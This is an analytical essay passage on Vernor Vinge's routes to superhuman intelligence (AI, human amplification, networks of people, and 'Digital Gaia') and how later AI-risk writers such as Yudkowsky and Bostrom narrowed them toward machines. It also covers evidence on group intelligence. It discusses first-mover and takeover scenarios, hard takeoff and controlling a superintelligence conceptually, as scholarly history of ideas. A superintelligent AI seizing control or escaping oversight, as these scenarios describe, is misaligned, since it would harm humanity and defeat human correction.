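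In an earlier talk to computing professionals, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) called such devices an economic miracle that could make most goods extremely cheap, but also a single point of failure. If everything depends on similar semiconductors, one cause, such as an electromagnetic pulse, could stop everything at once. He thought people tended to ignore a catastrophic risk if they could not quantify it and the rewards kept growing. He wanted to encourage hobbyists who worked without semiconductors, because they might save civilization even if they saved few lives.

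At that point, Vinge still associated these devices waking up with a soft takeoff. He thought that if the takeoff lasted years, people might have time to plan and to build goodwill with the new entities.

By 2012 he was afraid of what would happen if the devices kept working. He held up a pen and pointed out that everyone knew what it would do if he let go, and that the doors at the end of the room would still be there after the talk. He feared that in a world of Digital Gaia, physical reality would have only the stability "that we currently associate with financial markets", and that people would start gaming it.

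The comparison with markets shows how this could go wrong without any malicious machine. In a market, falling prices lead some traders to sell, which lowers prices further and leads others to sell, although none of them wants a crash. Devices that respond to one another could do the same. For example, if a building's doors unlock when enough nearby sensors report smoke, a thief who fakes those reports can open them, and other systems that react to open doors will then do things nobody planned.

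However, this argument is about instability, and it would apply even if the devices never became intelligent. Digital Gaia is less developed than the other routes to superhuman intelligence, since Vinge did not explain how billions of simple processors would come to solve problems better than people do. It is more credible as a danger because much less has to happen first. Vinge admitted that he had no opinion about how to cure the financial markets and even less idea how to grapple with Digital Gaia.

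### Humans plus the Internet

In his 2012 Singularity Summit talk, *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, Vinge said that the range of possible paths was quite large and that people had not examined it enough. He thought classical AI was going very well and amplification fine, but he described the combination of humans and the Internet as going "very, very well".

His main reason was the number of people available. He described the world's seven billion people as machines that could already pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Hundreds of millions of them were already taking part online, and he thought that together they formed a more powerful intellectual institution than any in the past.

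He gave two kinds of example. In Foldit, an online game in which players fold proteins, a few people with no training in biology had proved better than molecular biologists at seeing how a protein would fold. In astronomy, volunteers had searched very large collections of data for patterns. Some projects that the organisers expected to take about a year were finished 100 hours after they opened.

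Earlier that summer, Vinge had given a talk on what he called group minds, in which many people and computers work over a network as one problem-solver. According to the host's account, *Vernor Vinge on Group Minds*, he suggested that tools for combining human thinking might offer a path to the Singularity more likely to be benign than AI.

Vinge used a more mixed set of criteria to classify group minds. He sorted them by size, from two members to seven billion, and by how long they last, from seconds to about ten years, which he jokingly called forever. Some form from the bottom up and others from the top down. Some have a narrow goal, such as a single crowdsourced task, and others have a broad one. They also differ in how they are governed, how quickly they can change their goals, and why members take part. A group mind might be controlled by another group, or have members who do not know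 they belong to it.

One of Vinge's categories was malignancy, which covered groups that steal, kill or blow things up, and he listed hijacking, infiltration and misinformation among their weaknesses. He thought a very large group with broad goals was a good thing on the whole, except for a nationalist movement in a large country, which a government might encourage and then lose control of.

### Could a human first mover guide the rest?

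A first mover is the first superhuman intelligence to arrive, which may be able to shape or block the others. In 2010 Vinge compared the coming era to the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago. He wondered whether a similar variety of minds would develop or whether the first movers would prevent it. In 2012 he noted that first movers in biology had done terrible things to potential competitors, but he did not expect this to happen again. He thought there was a good chance that humans plus the Internet would come first. He expected that they would not wipe out the machines, because humans cannot resist tinkering with them. He also thought this first mover would have a very good chance of guiding later developments safely, because it would be "profoundly human".

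Someone in the audience asked how the crowd would do that in practice. Vinge said he was tempted not to answer, because one reason for wanting a group mind was to have something smart enough to work it out. He then suggested that a group mind could examine more of what might go wrong and more ways to prevent it.

This expectation is reasonable, since thousands of people looking at a plan will probably find faults that the planners missed. But finding a danger is easier than getting everyone to avoid it, and Vinge's examples involve no such effort to change what people do. In Foldit and the astronomy projects, someone else had chosen the goal, and nobody lost anything if the group succeeded. Foldit also worked by finding a few exceptional players, so it is better evidence that networks can locate talent than that crowds are wise. Guiding the development of superhuman minds would mean telling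 some companies and governments to stop doing what they wanted.

The timing is also a problem. The astronomy volunteers needed 100 hours for a task that experts had prepared for them. Vinge defined a hard takeoff as a transition that takes perhaps less than 100 hours. At the volunteers' speed, a crowd would finish one well-defined job by the time the takeoff was over. For his answer to work, either the takeoff has to be soft or the crowd has to provide its guidance long before the takeoff begins.

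Even in a soft takeoff, the human first mover might not stay ahead for long. Vinge said in 2010 that the group's human side was limited to a few billion people, however good the networks became, while the machine side had much more room to grow. Suppose that 500 million people take part today. Recruiting all seven billion would multiply the number of minds by 14, which is a little less than four doublings. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows by as much in under six years and then keeps growing. Better software could get more out of the same people, so the number of people does not set a firm limit on what the group can do. But machines would do a growing share of its thinking, and Vinge trusted the group because it was human.

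The fondness for tinkering helps less than Vinge supposed. It may well stop people from destroying their machines, but he had also imagined researchers setting off the Singularity by accident while tinkering, so the same habit would produce the rivals that the group was meant to guide.

It would also be hard to pursue the route Vinge hoped for without advancing the one he feared. He thought that several kinds of group mind would hardly exist without wearable computers and sensors everywhere, which are also the parts of Digital Gaia. He also worried about people he called Breakers, who wreck things, sometimes simply because they can. They may be a small minority, but breaking things is easier than making them. If one person in 100,000 were a Breaker, a group of 500 million would contain 5,000. Vinge was encouraged that Wikipedia had survived such people so far. But Wikipedia's editors can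 restore a damaged page in seconds, whereas a mistake in guiding a superhuman intelligence might be permanent.

Vinge's more modest claim holds up better. He said in 2010 that humans and their near-term enhancements were a kind of first mover, able to keep up with early events and perhaps influence them. That claim requires only that people act while they are still the most capable minds.

In 1998 Vinge thought that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and would not especially depend on the humans left behind. By 2010 he suspected that machines might never overcome some of their disadvantages compared with biological life. Even if they did, he argued, they should welcome ordinary humans as an "all-purpose backup" in case of disaster. That would give a superhuman intelligence a reason to keep some humans alive even if it didn't take their advice.

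## Did later writing on AI risk drop the other routes?

Vinge noticed in 1993 that people who spoke of creating superhuman beings usually had an AI project in mind, and in 2012 he still thought that people had not examined the other paths enough. Later writers on AI risk only partly dropped the other three routes. The leading writers knew about the routes that build on humans and generally said something about them, but they stopped expecting those routes to produce the first superhuman intelligence and found other uses for them.

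A writer can drop a route by never mentioning it, which suggests an oversight, or by explaining why it matters less, and that explanation can be right or wrong. A writer may also stop treating the route as a way to reach superhuman intelligence but still discuss it as a danger, or as a remedy for the danger from machines.

This section compares an email debate from 1998, two Singularity Institute publications from 2001 and 2010, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The sample is selective, and its variety is limited because Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known writers on AI risk, contributed to three of the four works. It can show what happened to Vinge's routes in one influential line of writing up to 2014, but not how many authors followed that line.

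### The debate of 1998

In September 1998, members of the Extropians email list spent two weeks debating Vinge's Singularity. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to take humans beyond their present limits, so they had good reason to care about amplification. A selection of fifteen posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) includes two from Vinge.

Vinge restated his essay's four mechanisms and added notes to two of them. He thought AI had a high chance of a hard takeoff. He thought amplification might develop slowly but become explosive once it arrived, and that it could "sneak up on us" from research that did not seem relevant. Two more possibilities had impressed him since 1993. One was a system of many small processors spread through the world, similar to what he later called Digital Gaia. The other was Metaman, from a book by Gregory Stock, in which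 humanity and its machines gradually merge into a single organism. Vinge expected Metaman to arrive very gently, and an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had said that it happened centuries ago.

He then ranked the outcomes from most to least probable, while remarking that it was foolish to bet:

1. a very hard takeoff with "fine-grained distribution", meaning the many small processors;
2. no Singularity, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity;
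3. intelligence amplification, tied with Metaman.

After these entries, the list ends with an ellipsis. It includes neither an ordinary AI project nor biology. The top entry could involve a good deal of AI, since all those processors would need software, but it is still very different from one machine waking up in a laboratory. Vinge did not keep to this ranking, and by 2005 he associated such devices with a soft takeoff instead. Still, five years after the essay, he ranked amplification above anything resembling the single-machine scenario.

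Robin Hanson had been trying to get the list to discuss only Vinge's version of the Singularity. He had complained a few days earlier that these discussions always broke up into lists of possibilities, so no single view received enough criticism to make progress. He gave up after reading Vinge's reply, concluding that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

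Hanson had a point that a claim covering machines, networks and improved brains is hard to criticise, because an objection to one of them doesn't affect the others. Another member, John Clark, had already answered Hanson this way, saying that AI was only one path and "you only need one path to go somewhere". Vinge had made the same argument in 1993. It is a reasonable argument for expecting superhuman intelligence of some kind, but it doesn't help anyone work out how a superhuman mind would behave or how to make it safe, because that requires choosing a path.

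Damien Sullivan argued that the network route had already happened. Companies and markets connect people through language, writing and prices, and they produce things that no one person fully understands, such as a Boeing 747. A chief executive has a human mind but relies on a superhuman amount of work that others have already done. Sullivan thought direct links between brains would be revolutionary for individuals, but above that level would mostly make the existing system more efficient.

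Sullivan thinks superhuman intelligence is compatible with ordinary life because people already live with it. This view keeps the network route but removes what made it alarming. Vinge would presumably have replied that he did not mean companies, since he expected the Singularity to end the human era and companies have not ended it.

Yudkowsky was more interested in what would happen next. He argued that once technology can improve intelligence, progress feeds on itself, whether the improved minds are AIs, uploaded humans or people with modified brains. But he was betting on AI, and on building it himself. With as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he thought he could build a superhuman machine within five years. He expected the Singularity between an hour and a year after that. He thought he could still do it with much less computing power, using a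 substantial fraction of the Internet as it was in 1998, though it might take him ten years.

That last remark changes the network route into one that would produce an awakened computer spread over many machines. The Internet's users supply much of the intelligence in Vinge's version but none in Yudkowsky's, where the Internet only provides processors to run an AI.

Yudkowsky also offered a good explanation of why people disagreed about routes. In a parody of the King James Bible, he had the Singularity reveal itself to each person according to their profession. Vinge the mathematician saw a point where models break down, Drexler the nanotechnologist saw complete control over matter, and Hanson the economist saw a revolution that would proceed at a rapid but knowable pace. Yudkowsky, who called himself a cognitive engineer, saw intelligence as the source of all power. The explanation also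 applies to him, since he thought he could program a mind and would naturally expect minds to come from programming.

### AI first, amplification afterwards

Three years later, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) explained how he would build a machine that stayed benevolent while it improved itself. He published the nearly book-length work through the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit he had helped found.

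In his glossary, Yudkowsky defined the Singularity as the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence, a definition as broad as Vinge's. But his default scenario was a single "seed" AI, a program designed to improve itself, which becomes superintelligent and acquires extremely advanced technology as fast as the physical world allows. He stressed that he considered this the most likely outcome, not just the one with the highest stakes.

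Yudkowsky expected machines to come first because he thought self-modifying AI was "the easiest path to transhumanity", whereas Vinge had thought amplification was easier. This disagreement matters more than any difference over definitions. If Vinge was right, amplified people will probably exist before the first superhuman machine and can help deal with it. If Yudkowsky was right, the machine will arrive while people are much as they are now, so giving it good motives from the start becomes extremely important.

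In his FAQ, Yudkowsky did consider whether it would be safer for an uploaded human, or a community of them, to become the first superintelligence. He answered that ideally the AI would be so plainly trustworthy that people would prefer it even if they had a working uploading machine. If the AI fell short of that, they would have to compare the risks, including the risk that a war or someone else's unfriendly AI would destroy everyone while they waited. He also saw little advantage in a community, arguing that humans need to work in groups only because of limits that an AI would not share.

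Yudkowsky named human-based alternatives and gave reasons for setting them aside, but amplification still has an important place in the book's account of life after the Singularity. In the future he hoped for, a friendly superintelligence would offer every living person the chance to upload and an equal share of the Solar System, and would make people superintelligent if they asked. He expected improved humans to be one result of the Singularity, whereas Vinge had listed them among its possible causes.

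The change of order also gave Yudkowsky an answer to Vinge's worry about an elite. He wrote that a Singularity that benefited only the rich would have to be slow and happen without a friendly AI. A friendly superintelligence would not care how much money anyone had. This is a good answer if the friendly AI arrives first, but some people may become far more capable than others if amplification arrives before there is any superintelligence to share the benefits.

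Yudkowsky had another reason to concentrate on extremely powerful machines. He thought that people designing a friendly AI should assume a takeoff lasting weeks or hours and a machine that does not need human cooperation, because a design that works in those conditions should also work in easier ones. Similarly, a cautious engineer designing a toll bridge assumes that ten times as many people as expected will use it, mostly in fifteen-ton trucks, even though a cautious estimate of the bridge's revenue would assume half as many as expected.

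But this rule does not favour assuming that there will be only one machine. In his table of assumptions, Yudkowsky listed a single AI on the comfortable side. On the cautious side he listed many AIs with different goals, perhaps with their own society, because one unfriendly AI among millions could severely damage humanity. He therefore forecast a single machine while knowing that it was not the hardest case to prepare for.

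### How Vinge's essay came to be about machines

Yudkowsky kept Vinge's broad definition in 2001, but he and others at the Institute did not keep it in 2010. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues began the abstract of a short paper, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), with I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. They then wrote that later authors had called this the "technological singularity", citing Vinge's 1993 essay and a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

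This simplification makes Vinge's Singularity another name for an event that only machines can start. It is understandable, because Vinge adopted Good's idea of a runaway, but it loses the wider wording that included improved humans and networks of people. Kurzweil is also an odd source to cite for it, since his book is subtitled *When Humans Transcend Biology*.

A reader who knew Vinge only from this abstract would think that he had given Good's idea a more exciting name, and would have no reason to look in the essay for three more routes. The paper did not argue against those routes or say that it was leaving them out, but its definition did not cover them.

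The paper was about AI, as its title indicates, so it did not have to cover amplification. Its recommended reading covered six subjects, from self-modifying systems to the possible causes of human extinction, but not improving human minds. For a general overview, it recommended a chapter by Yudkowsky (2008) in *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

Later in the paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues returned to humans as a way of making AI safer. They suggested research on whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular person's brain in software. The advantage is that researchers could choose someone whose motives they already knew. The researchers would still have to prevent dangerous evolution among the copies, which the paper listed as a separate problem.

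Emulation is awkward to classify because it begins with a human mind and ends with a program. It was not one of Vinge's four routes. In 1998 he said it had the special virtue of sidestepping most people's arguments that superhuman intelligence is impossible, although its most conservative form would give only weak superhumanity. Writers at the Institute called it a route to safe AI. The Institute kept more of Vinge's range of routes if an emulated person counts as an amplified human than if the emulation counts as a machine.

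The authors also wanted society to get better at handling evidence about major risks. They recommended studying the biases that distort people's thinking about catastrophes, improving forecasts, combining expert opinions better, and cooperating internationally to avoid an arms race. These proposals somewhat resemble Vinge's group minds but are much more modest, since the authors expected better-informed institutions only to improve the odds.

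Their account of the goals a friendly AI should have even includes a kind of amplified human. They suggested that programmers might tell the AI to do what people would ask for if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did, and could reflect on and modify themselves as it could. Such people would be strongly amplified by Vinge's standards, but nobody would have to create them, because the AI would only need to work out what they would want.

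In 2012 Vinge spoke at the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference, where the moderator gave the narrower reading and said that the 1993 essay was about superhuman artificial intelligence. Vinge had written "superhuman intelligence". Adding "artificial" excludes every route except the awakened computer, unless a group of people with computers also counts as artificial. Vinge then used his talk to discuss the other routes.

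The Institute chose to work on AI well before its authors narrowed Vinge's idea. It had "Artificial Intelligence" in its name by 2001, while Yudkowsky was still using the broad definition, and it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dropping the word "Singularity" altogether. The people who cited Vinge as a writer on machines were already working on machines, so careless citation doesn't explain the narrowing. But their citations made it harder for newcomers to see that there had been a choice of routes.

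Vinge also made the simplification easier by listing computers first and spending much of the essay on hardware. A hurried reader could conclude that the essay was mostly about AI, which is roughly true of how Vinge divided his space.

### Bostrom's five paths

*Superintelligence* is the best evidence against the idea that writers on AI risk forgot the other routes. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had been discussing the Singularity with the same people in 1998. In the second chapter of his book he names five paths to superintelligence:

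1. artificial intelligence;
2. whole brain emulation;
3. biological cognition, which means improving the human brain, for example through genetic selection;
4. brain-computer interfaces;
5. networks and organisations.

Bostrom's list includes all four of Vinge's routes and adds emulation. He considers each route and explains his ranking. He thinks biological improvement could work but would be slow, doubts that implants would do much for healthy people, and expects better networks to make groups smarter gradually.

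Bostrom even gives the network route a clearer goal than Vinge did. His third chapter describes three forms that superintelligence might take. Speed and quality superintelligence correspond to Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity. The third form, collective superintelligence, is a system of many lesser minds that together far outperform any present system. This gives the network route its own category, which it lacked in Vinge's essay.

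After this survey, however, Bostrom writes mostly about machines, which he expects to have the greatest potential in the end. His long discussion of how to control a superintelligence is largely about an artificial one, and the human routes reappear there partly as a way to solve that problem. One of his methods for giving a superintelligence acceptable motives is augmentation, which means starting with a mind that already has decent motives, such as a human one, and making it more intelligent.

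Bostrom did examine Vinge's other routes, but he judged them less important than AI and devoted most of his remaining pages to a thorough treatment of AI. That was sensible if his ranking was right, but if it was wrong, he gave rather little space to several other dangers.

### Enthusiasts and worriers

Transhumanists kept amplification because they wanted it. On the Extropians list, Michael Lorrey argued that the Singularity is like a horizon, which nobody ever reaches. He expected people to become more intelligent as they approached it, so they would understand more and what had looked incomprehensible would begin to look normal. Moravec had told Vinge something similar on the river boat in 1982.

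Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would probably see it that way, but he doubted that it would still be the same person. A four-cell embryo grows into a child, and one could call the child an enhanced embryo, but the change is so large that the description seems wrong. In the debate with Finney and colleagues, he also pointed to distributed computer systems, in which processes constantly start, stop and move around. If some of those processes were as powerful as a human mind, it would be hard to keep track of who had been improved. Amplification therefore reassured Vinge less than it did its enthusiasts, because it might not preserve the person who had hoped to benefit.

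Most enthusiasts evidently did not share this doubt, or were not put off by it. Vinge complained in 2010 that they had concentrated on human-centred possibilities for twenty years. The shortage of writing about amplification was therefore largely confined to people who wrote about the dangers.

The two kinds of writing came from overlapping groups of people. Yudkowsky posted his views on AI to a transhumanist email list and circulated a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* among transhumanists in April 2001, two months before the finished version. He wanted people to grow without limit in intelligence, and he also thought a badly designed AI could kill them all. These views are consistent, and a friendly AI was meant to allow that growth while avoiding that danger.

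These writers nevertheless ended up dividing Vinge's subject in a way he had not, mainly associating hope with improved humans and danger with machines. Enthusiasts for human enhancement had little reason to dwell on Vinge's fear of what amplified people might do to everyone else. People who expected AI to come first also had little reason to, because the outcome would already depend on the AI by the time amplified people existed.

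### Which routes survived, and as what?

The table shows how each source treated the three routes that build on humans. Vinge has his own row because his 1998 view differed so much from the others'.

| Source | Network route | Interface route | Biological route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge in 1998 | Kept as a live route, with Metaman tied for third place | Kept as a live route, with amplification tied for third place | Named but not ranked |
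| Others in Finney and colleagues | Already here, as companies and markets (Sullivan) | Revolutionary for individuals, but not much change above that level (Sullivan) | Modified brains named in passing, with AI preferred (Yudkowsky) |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Set aside in favour of one AI | Set aside, because AI is easier; upgrades for people come later | Set aside, because AI is easier; upgrades for people come later |
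| Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | Absent as a route; better institutions proposed as a remedy | Absent | Absent; brain emulation, a related idea, proposed as a remedy |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Named as a path and ranked below AI | Named as a path and ranked below AI | Named as a path and ranked below AI; augmentation also a possible remedy |

No writer in the table treats one of these routes mainly as a danger. Yudkowsky came closest in 2001, when he held that uploaded humans would be less trustworthy than a well-built AI, but he gave this as a reason to build the AI first, not to prepare for uploaded humans. The absence of writers who saw these routes mainly as dangers is more interesting than the blank cells for 2010, because it holds for every row and does not depend on how much space an author had.

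"Dropped" is also slightly misleading, since it suggests that people once gave the four routes equal attention. Vinge's 1993 remark shows that AI projects already dominated people's ideas about superhuman beings. He was trying to widen the discussion, and on the Extropians list he briefly succeeded, to Hanson's annoyance. Writers on AI risk then returned to the route most people had already been imagining.

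Only the 2010 paper can be said to have forgotten the other routes, since it leaves them out of its definition of the Singularity without giving a reason. Yudkowsky in 2001 and Bostrom in 2014 dropped them because they judged that a machine would reach superhuman intelligence first or go further, so they planned for the machine. Whether that was a mistake depends on how good their reasons were, and the reasons are different for each route.

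## Why was the network that wakes up set aside?

Bostrom included networks and organisations among his five paths to superintelligence but gave them about a page and a half. He and other writers doubted that a network could wake up, that it could improve suddenly, and that its human members could keep up with machines. Some also questioned whether "superintelligent" means anything when applied to a group. These are good reasons to doubt that the Internet and its users will one day become a superhuman mind, but they are much weaker against a network of AI agents, the form in which the idea has returned.

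### Bostrom's more plausible story

Bostrom was thinking of people linked to one another and to their software. *SRG 4*, the notes for one week of a 2014 online reading group on *Superintelligence*, lists what he thought would make such a system more capable: better communication channels, well-aligned incentives, fewer bureaucratic failures and better ways of combining information. He considered the Internet as a whole a contender.

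He measured a collective superintelligence against the groups of the early twenty-first century because human groups have already improved so much. He thought humanity today might be close to superintelligent compared with the people of the Pleistocene.

Nick Bostrom also considered whether the Internet might wake up, asking in a passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s* whether it could become "a virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect". The obvious objection is that an intelligent machine is hard enough to build on purpose, so nobody should expect one to appear by accident.

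Bostrom answered with a version that depends much less on accident. Many people spend years improving the Internet's search methods, data formats, software agents and the rules for how those agents interact. Eventually the network has all the computing power it could need but lacks one crucial ingredient. When someone adds it, the system might "blaze up with superintelligence".

Bostrom's version is more believable than a spontaneous awakening, but its users are the engineers who build the mind rather than part of the mind itself, as they were in Vinge's. Bostrom acknowledged that his scenario merges with the artificial intelligence path, which he had already discussed. He did not say what the missing ingredient was, although the scenario's suddenness depends entirely on it.

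### Does "waking up" explain anything?

Yudkowsky stated the underlying objection in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), though he was not writing about the Internet. He objected to offering "emergence" as the explanation itself, but he accepted the claim that one thing emerges from another if a specific model follows, as when physicists explain chemistry by the interactions of atoms. Someone who learns that intelligence is emergent can make no new predictions about minds. Yudkowsky suggested deleting the word from a sentence to see whether the meaning changes.

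Vinge's phrase does badly on this test. If two people in 1993 had disagreed about whether the Internet would wake up by 2030, they could not have used the phrase to work out how many users it needed, which connections mattered, or what anyone would notice the year before.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* defends the word "emergence" because it conveys that the property comes from interactions among the parts. That is fair, since people who hear it know not to look for one brilliant computer at the centre of the network. But the word doesn't help them judge whether the property will ever appear.

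Global-brain researchers, who think of humanity and its networks as something like a developing nervous system, tried to explain how a network could wake up. The best known is the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen. *From World-Wide Web to Super-Brain* notes that website owners keep adding links to related pages, so the web's links gradually come to reflect which subjects belong together. Software could speed this up by strengthening the links that many users follow, much as connections between brain cells strengthen with use, and weakening the ones they ignore. If people often go from one page to a third by way of a second, the software can propose a direct link.

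This mechanism has the specific steps that Yudkowsky asked for. It predicts, for example, that pages people tend to read one after another will end up closely linked. But it produces only a very well-organised collection of pages. No step leads the web to set itself a goal or design a better web.

Heylighen did not expect a dramatic awakening. In an article carried by the Lifeboat Foundation, he calls adding consciousness to the network "more a matter of fine-tuning" than a leap to another level. One proposal in the article is to have the network track gaps in its own knowledge and act on them. An account published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, similarly describes a global brain that suggests solutions to people's problems and improves as it acquires more data and better algorithms, until no individual can compare with it. On this view, the network might well surpass people,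 but it would not wake up on a particular day.

An older objection comes from the nineteenth-century philosopher Herbert Spencer. According to *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, he thought a society resembled an organism in its growth, its complexity and the mutual dependence of its parts, but not in its mental life. In an animal, one part specialises in feeling and thinking while the others lose sensation. The members of a society are too separate to specialise in this way. The Internet has made them less separate than in Spencer's day, but no part of it thinks for the rest.

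Brains acquired their specialised structure because natural selection eliminated animals whose brains worked badly. There is only one Internet, so nothing can select among Internets for good thinking. Companies do compete to run parts of it, but that competition rewards whichever search engine or social network makes money. Somebody will probably have to design the network to become one mind, as in Bostrom's version rather than Vinge's.

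### Why wouldn't an organisation run away?

Bostrom thought networks and organisations were already improving gradually, whereas progress towards AI might be discontinuous. Gradual improvement gives people more time to respond, though only if they notice the need to. A writer who mainly fears a sudden loss of control therefore has an obvious reason to spend more time on AI.

It is unclear why organisations should improve only gradually. One member of the reading group rewrote Good's argument for an intelligence explosion with people in place of machines, so that an ultraintelligent person would produce still better people. The same substitution works for companies. Another participant observed that software appears nowhere in the argument, so anyone who expects runaway improvement in machines but not in companies needs to explain the difference.

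*Superintelligence 5*, the following week's notes, summarises the advantages Bostrom attributed to digital minds, which explain why the network was set aside. Their components could be ten million times faster than neurons, and engineers could easily edit the minds, copy them without limit and perhaps let them share memories. A company that discovers a better way of working has to persuade and retrain its staff, whose brains stay as they were, whereas a program could install an improvement in all its copies the same afternoon. The company's rivals will also copy a good discovery.

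Rapid, self-reinforcing improvement is therefore much more plausible for software than for people. Formal models of growth make a similar distinction between systems that humans limit and systems that improve themselves. The objection succeeds against the idea of runaway improvement by people alone, but it is less clear what happens when software makes up a growing part of the organisation.

### Slow members, and not enough of them

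Groups are often slower than the people in them. The notes in *Superintelligence 5* give the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee can react at once, but the company contributes only the procedures it worked out beforehand, over months or years.

Adding people does not solve this. The notes compare one person who thinks ten times faster with ten ordinary people, all looking for a fact on the Internet. If a search takes an ordinary person between four and six minutes, with every time in that range equally likely, the fast thinker needs thirty seconds on average. When the ten people search separately, the fastest of them takes about four minutes and eleven seconds on average. They could do better by dividing up the search, but then they would have to talk to one another, and the number of possible pairs rises from 45 among ten people to 499,500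 among a thousand.

A collective does best on work that people can divide into parts and do at the same time. It also benefits when its members know different things, although, according to the notes, one fast system could try different approaches in turn.

Science is the largest collective of this kind, and the reading group disagreed about whether enlarging it helps. Phil Goetz had used four lists of important advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientific journals grew by about the same factor, and he guessed that the number of scientists did too. If so, total important output stayed roughly flat, and he concluded that, to a first approximation, adding scientists now achieves nothing. He blamed organisation, since researchers can't read or even hear about most of each other's work.

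His method may have guaranteed this result, because a historian with room for a few hundred discoveries will choose a few hundred, whether scientists made a thousand or a million. Another participant thought it very doubtful that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

Others thought earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. A physicist in the discussion gave the example of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first paper on it, which was worth a Nobel Prize, involved putting it on a surface, attaching some wires and taking measurements at low temperature. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking two sheets with a layer of boron nitride between them, keeping them from touching, wiring the stack in exact places and then destroying the surface underneath.

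If bad organisation is the problem, a better network could bring enormous gains, and Goetz thought that fixing the organisation would have effects similar to a fast singularity. If discoveries are getting harder, a better network will help less, but a better machine might help less too, so the difficulty is no reason to prefer the awakened computer.

A participant quoted in *SRG 4* thought organisations probably could not become much more intelligent than they are. Another replied that a team of people with better and better AI has no upper limit. The first answered that most of the intelligence would then come from the AI. That seems right, at least in the long run, because the software can keep improving while the people change very little. The second insisted that people would still supply initiative and creativity and cover whatever the AI did badly, but this argument gets weaker as the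 AI gets better at those things.

### Is humanity already superintelligent?

If groups count as superintelligent, as Damien Sullivan readily accepted in the 1998 debate with Vinge, then superintelligence has existed for a long time and the word no longer describes something to prepare for. Bostrom avoided this problem by counting a group as superintelligent only if it vastly outperforms today's groups.

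Members of the reading group noticed a drawback to his solution. A machine counts as superintelligent if it greatly outperforms a human being, but a group has to outperform present-day humanity. If something special happens when a mind reaches a certain level, it ought to happen whether the mind is a machine or a company. His threshold can't be that level, because it depends on the date and on the kind of entity.

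One participant thought Bostrom's real interest was a single, inhuman system that suddenly becomes too powerful for all its rivals. Walmart and South Korea can do far more than any one person, but neither is likely to become invincible or to improve itself explosively. The participant complained that networks and organisations got only "a fairly dismissive page-and-a-half mention", while Bostrom gave several chapters to worlds full of emulated human minds, but conceded that the choice made sense for a book about inhuman systems and how AI might produce one in the near term.

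The complaint is justified as a point about definitions. Bostrom could have said that he cared about sudden, unbeatable power, and then asked which kinds of system might obtain it. He would probably have reached a similar ranking, but readers could have seen that he ranked human groups low because of a judgement about speed and power, not because of the definition of "superintelligence".

*machine learning futures 6* (2016), part of a critique of Bostrom's book, questions whether individual and collective intelligence are separate. Its author believes that people became intelligent by modelling one another in order to plan together, so cleverer individuals and more complex societies evolved side by side. If this is right, comparing one mind with a group is less straightforward than it seems, because the human mind is partly a product of groups. An artificial mind still wouldn't necessarily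 need a society, since engineers can train a machine on what human societies have already written down.

Robin Hanson, by contrast, treated group minds as the superintelligences worth studying now. He thought large organisations do most of their reasoning in parallel and devote too little of it to abstract questions. Loose crowds, which he called mobs, are hard to argue with because their members gain more from looking loyal than from being right. He favoured prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen and the prices combine their opinions. He also suggested that humanity might need better group minds before it could get better artificial minds, since groups will build the artificial ones. This gives even someone who expects AI to overtake the network route a reason to care about it.

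### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

Psychologists can test part of this. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, general intelligence, typically accounts for 30 to 50% of the differences in their scores. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in *Science* that small groups have a similar factor, which they called *c*.

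Two studies tested 699 people, the first in 40 groups of three and the second in 152 groups of two to five. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements together and negotiated over limited resources. One factor accounted for 43% of the differences between groups in the first study and 44% in the second. It also predicted how well groups in the first study later played draughts against a computer.

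The members' own intelligence seemed to matter surprisingly little. Across both studies, the correlation between a group's *c* and its members' average intelligence was only 0.15, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, when no one dominated the conversation, and when they included more women.

Later researchers disagreed about nearly all of this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and reported in 2017 that individual intelligence accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. They found no support for the effects of turn-taking or the number of women. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined earlier data the same year and concluded that a general factor explained little of groups' performance on most tasks. For groups that worked online, which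 matter most to Vinge's route, one team found the factor and another did not. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups and again found a *c* factor. In their analysis, the way a group worked together predicted this factor better than its members' skill.

The pooled result is the strongest evidence for *c*, although some of the people who proposed the factor also produced that result. But even a firmly established *c* would give the network route little support. Showing that a group which beats other groups at one task tends to beat them at others does not show that it beats its own best member, let alone that it has ideas no member could have had. The groups were also tiny. Nobody has run comparable tests on networks of millions, and it is hard to see how anyone could find enough of them to compare.

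### The global brain after chatbots

While writers on AI risk concentrated on machines, enthusiasts stayed interested in the global brain. *Intelligent and Distributed Systems*, a collection of transhumanist links on the researcher Anders Sandberg's Transhuman Page, listed distributed intelligence alongside AI in March 2000. But its warnings about conflict with people were under the heading of human-AI relations. One of its entries on global brains was about whether the Internet could help resolve conflicts after the Cold War.

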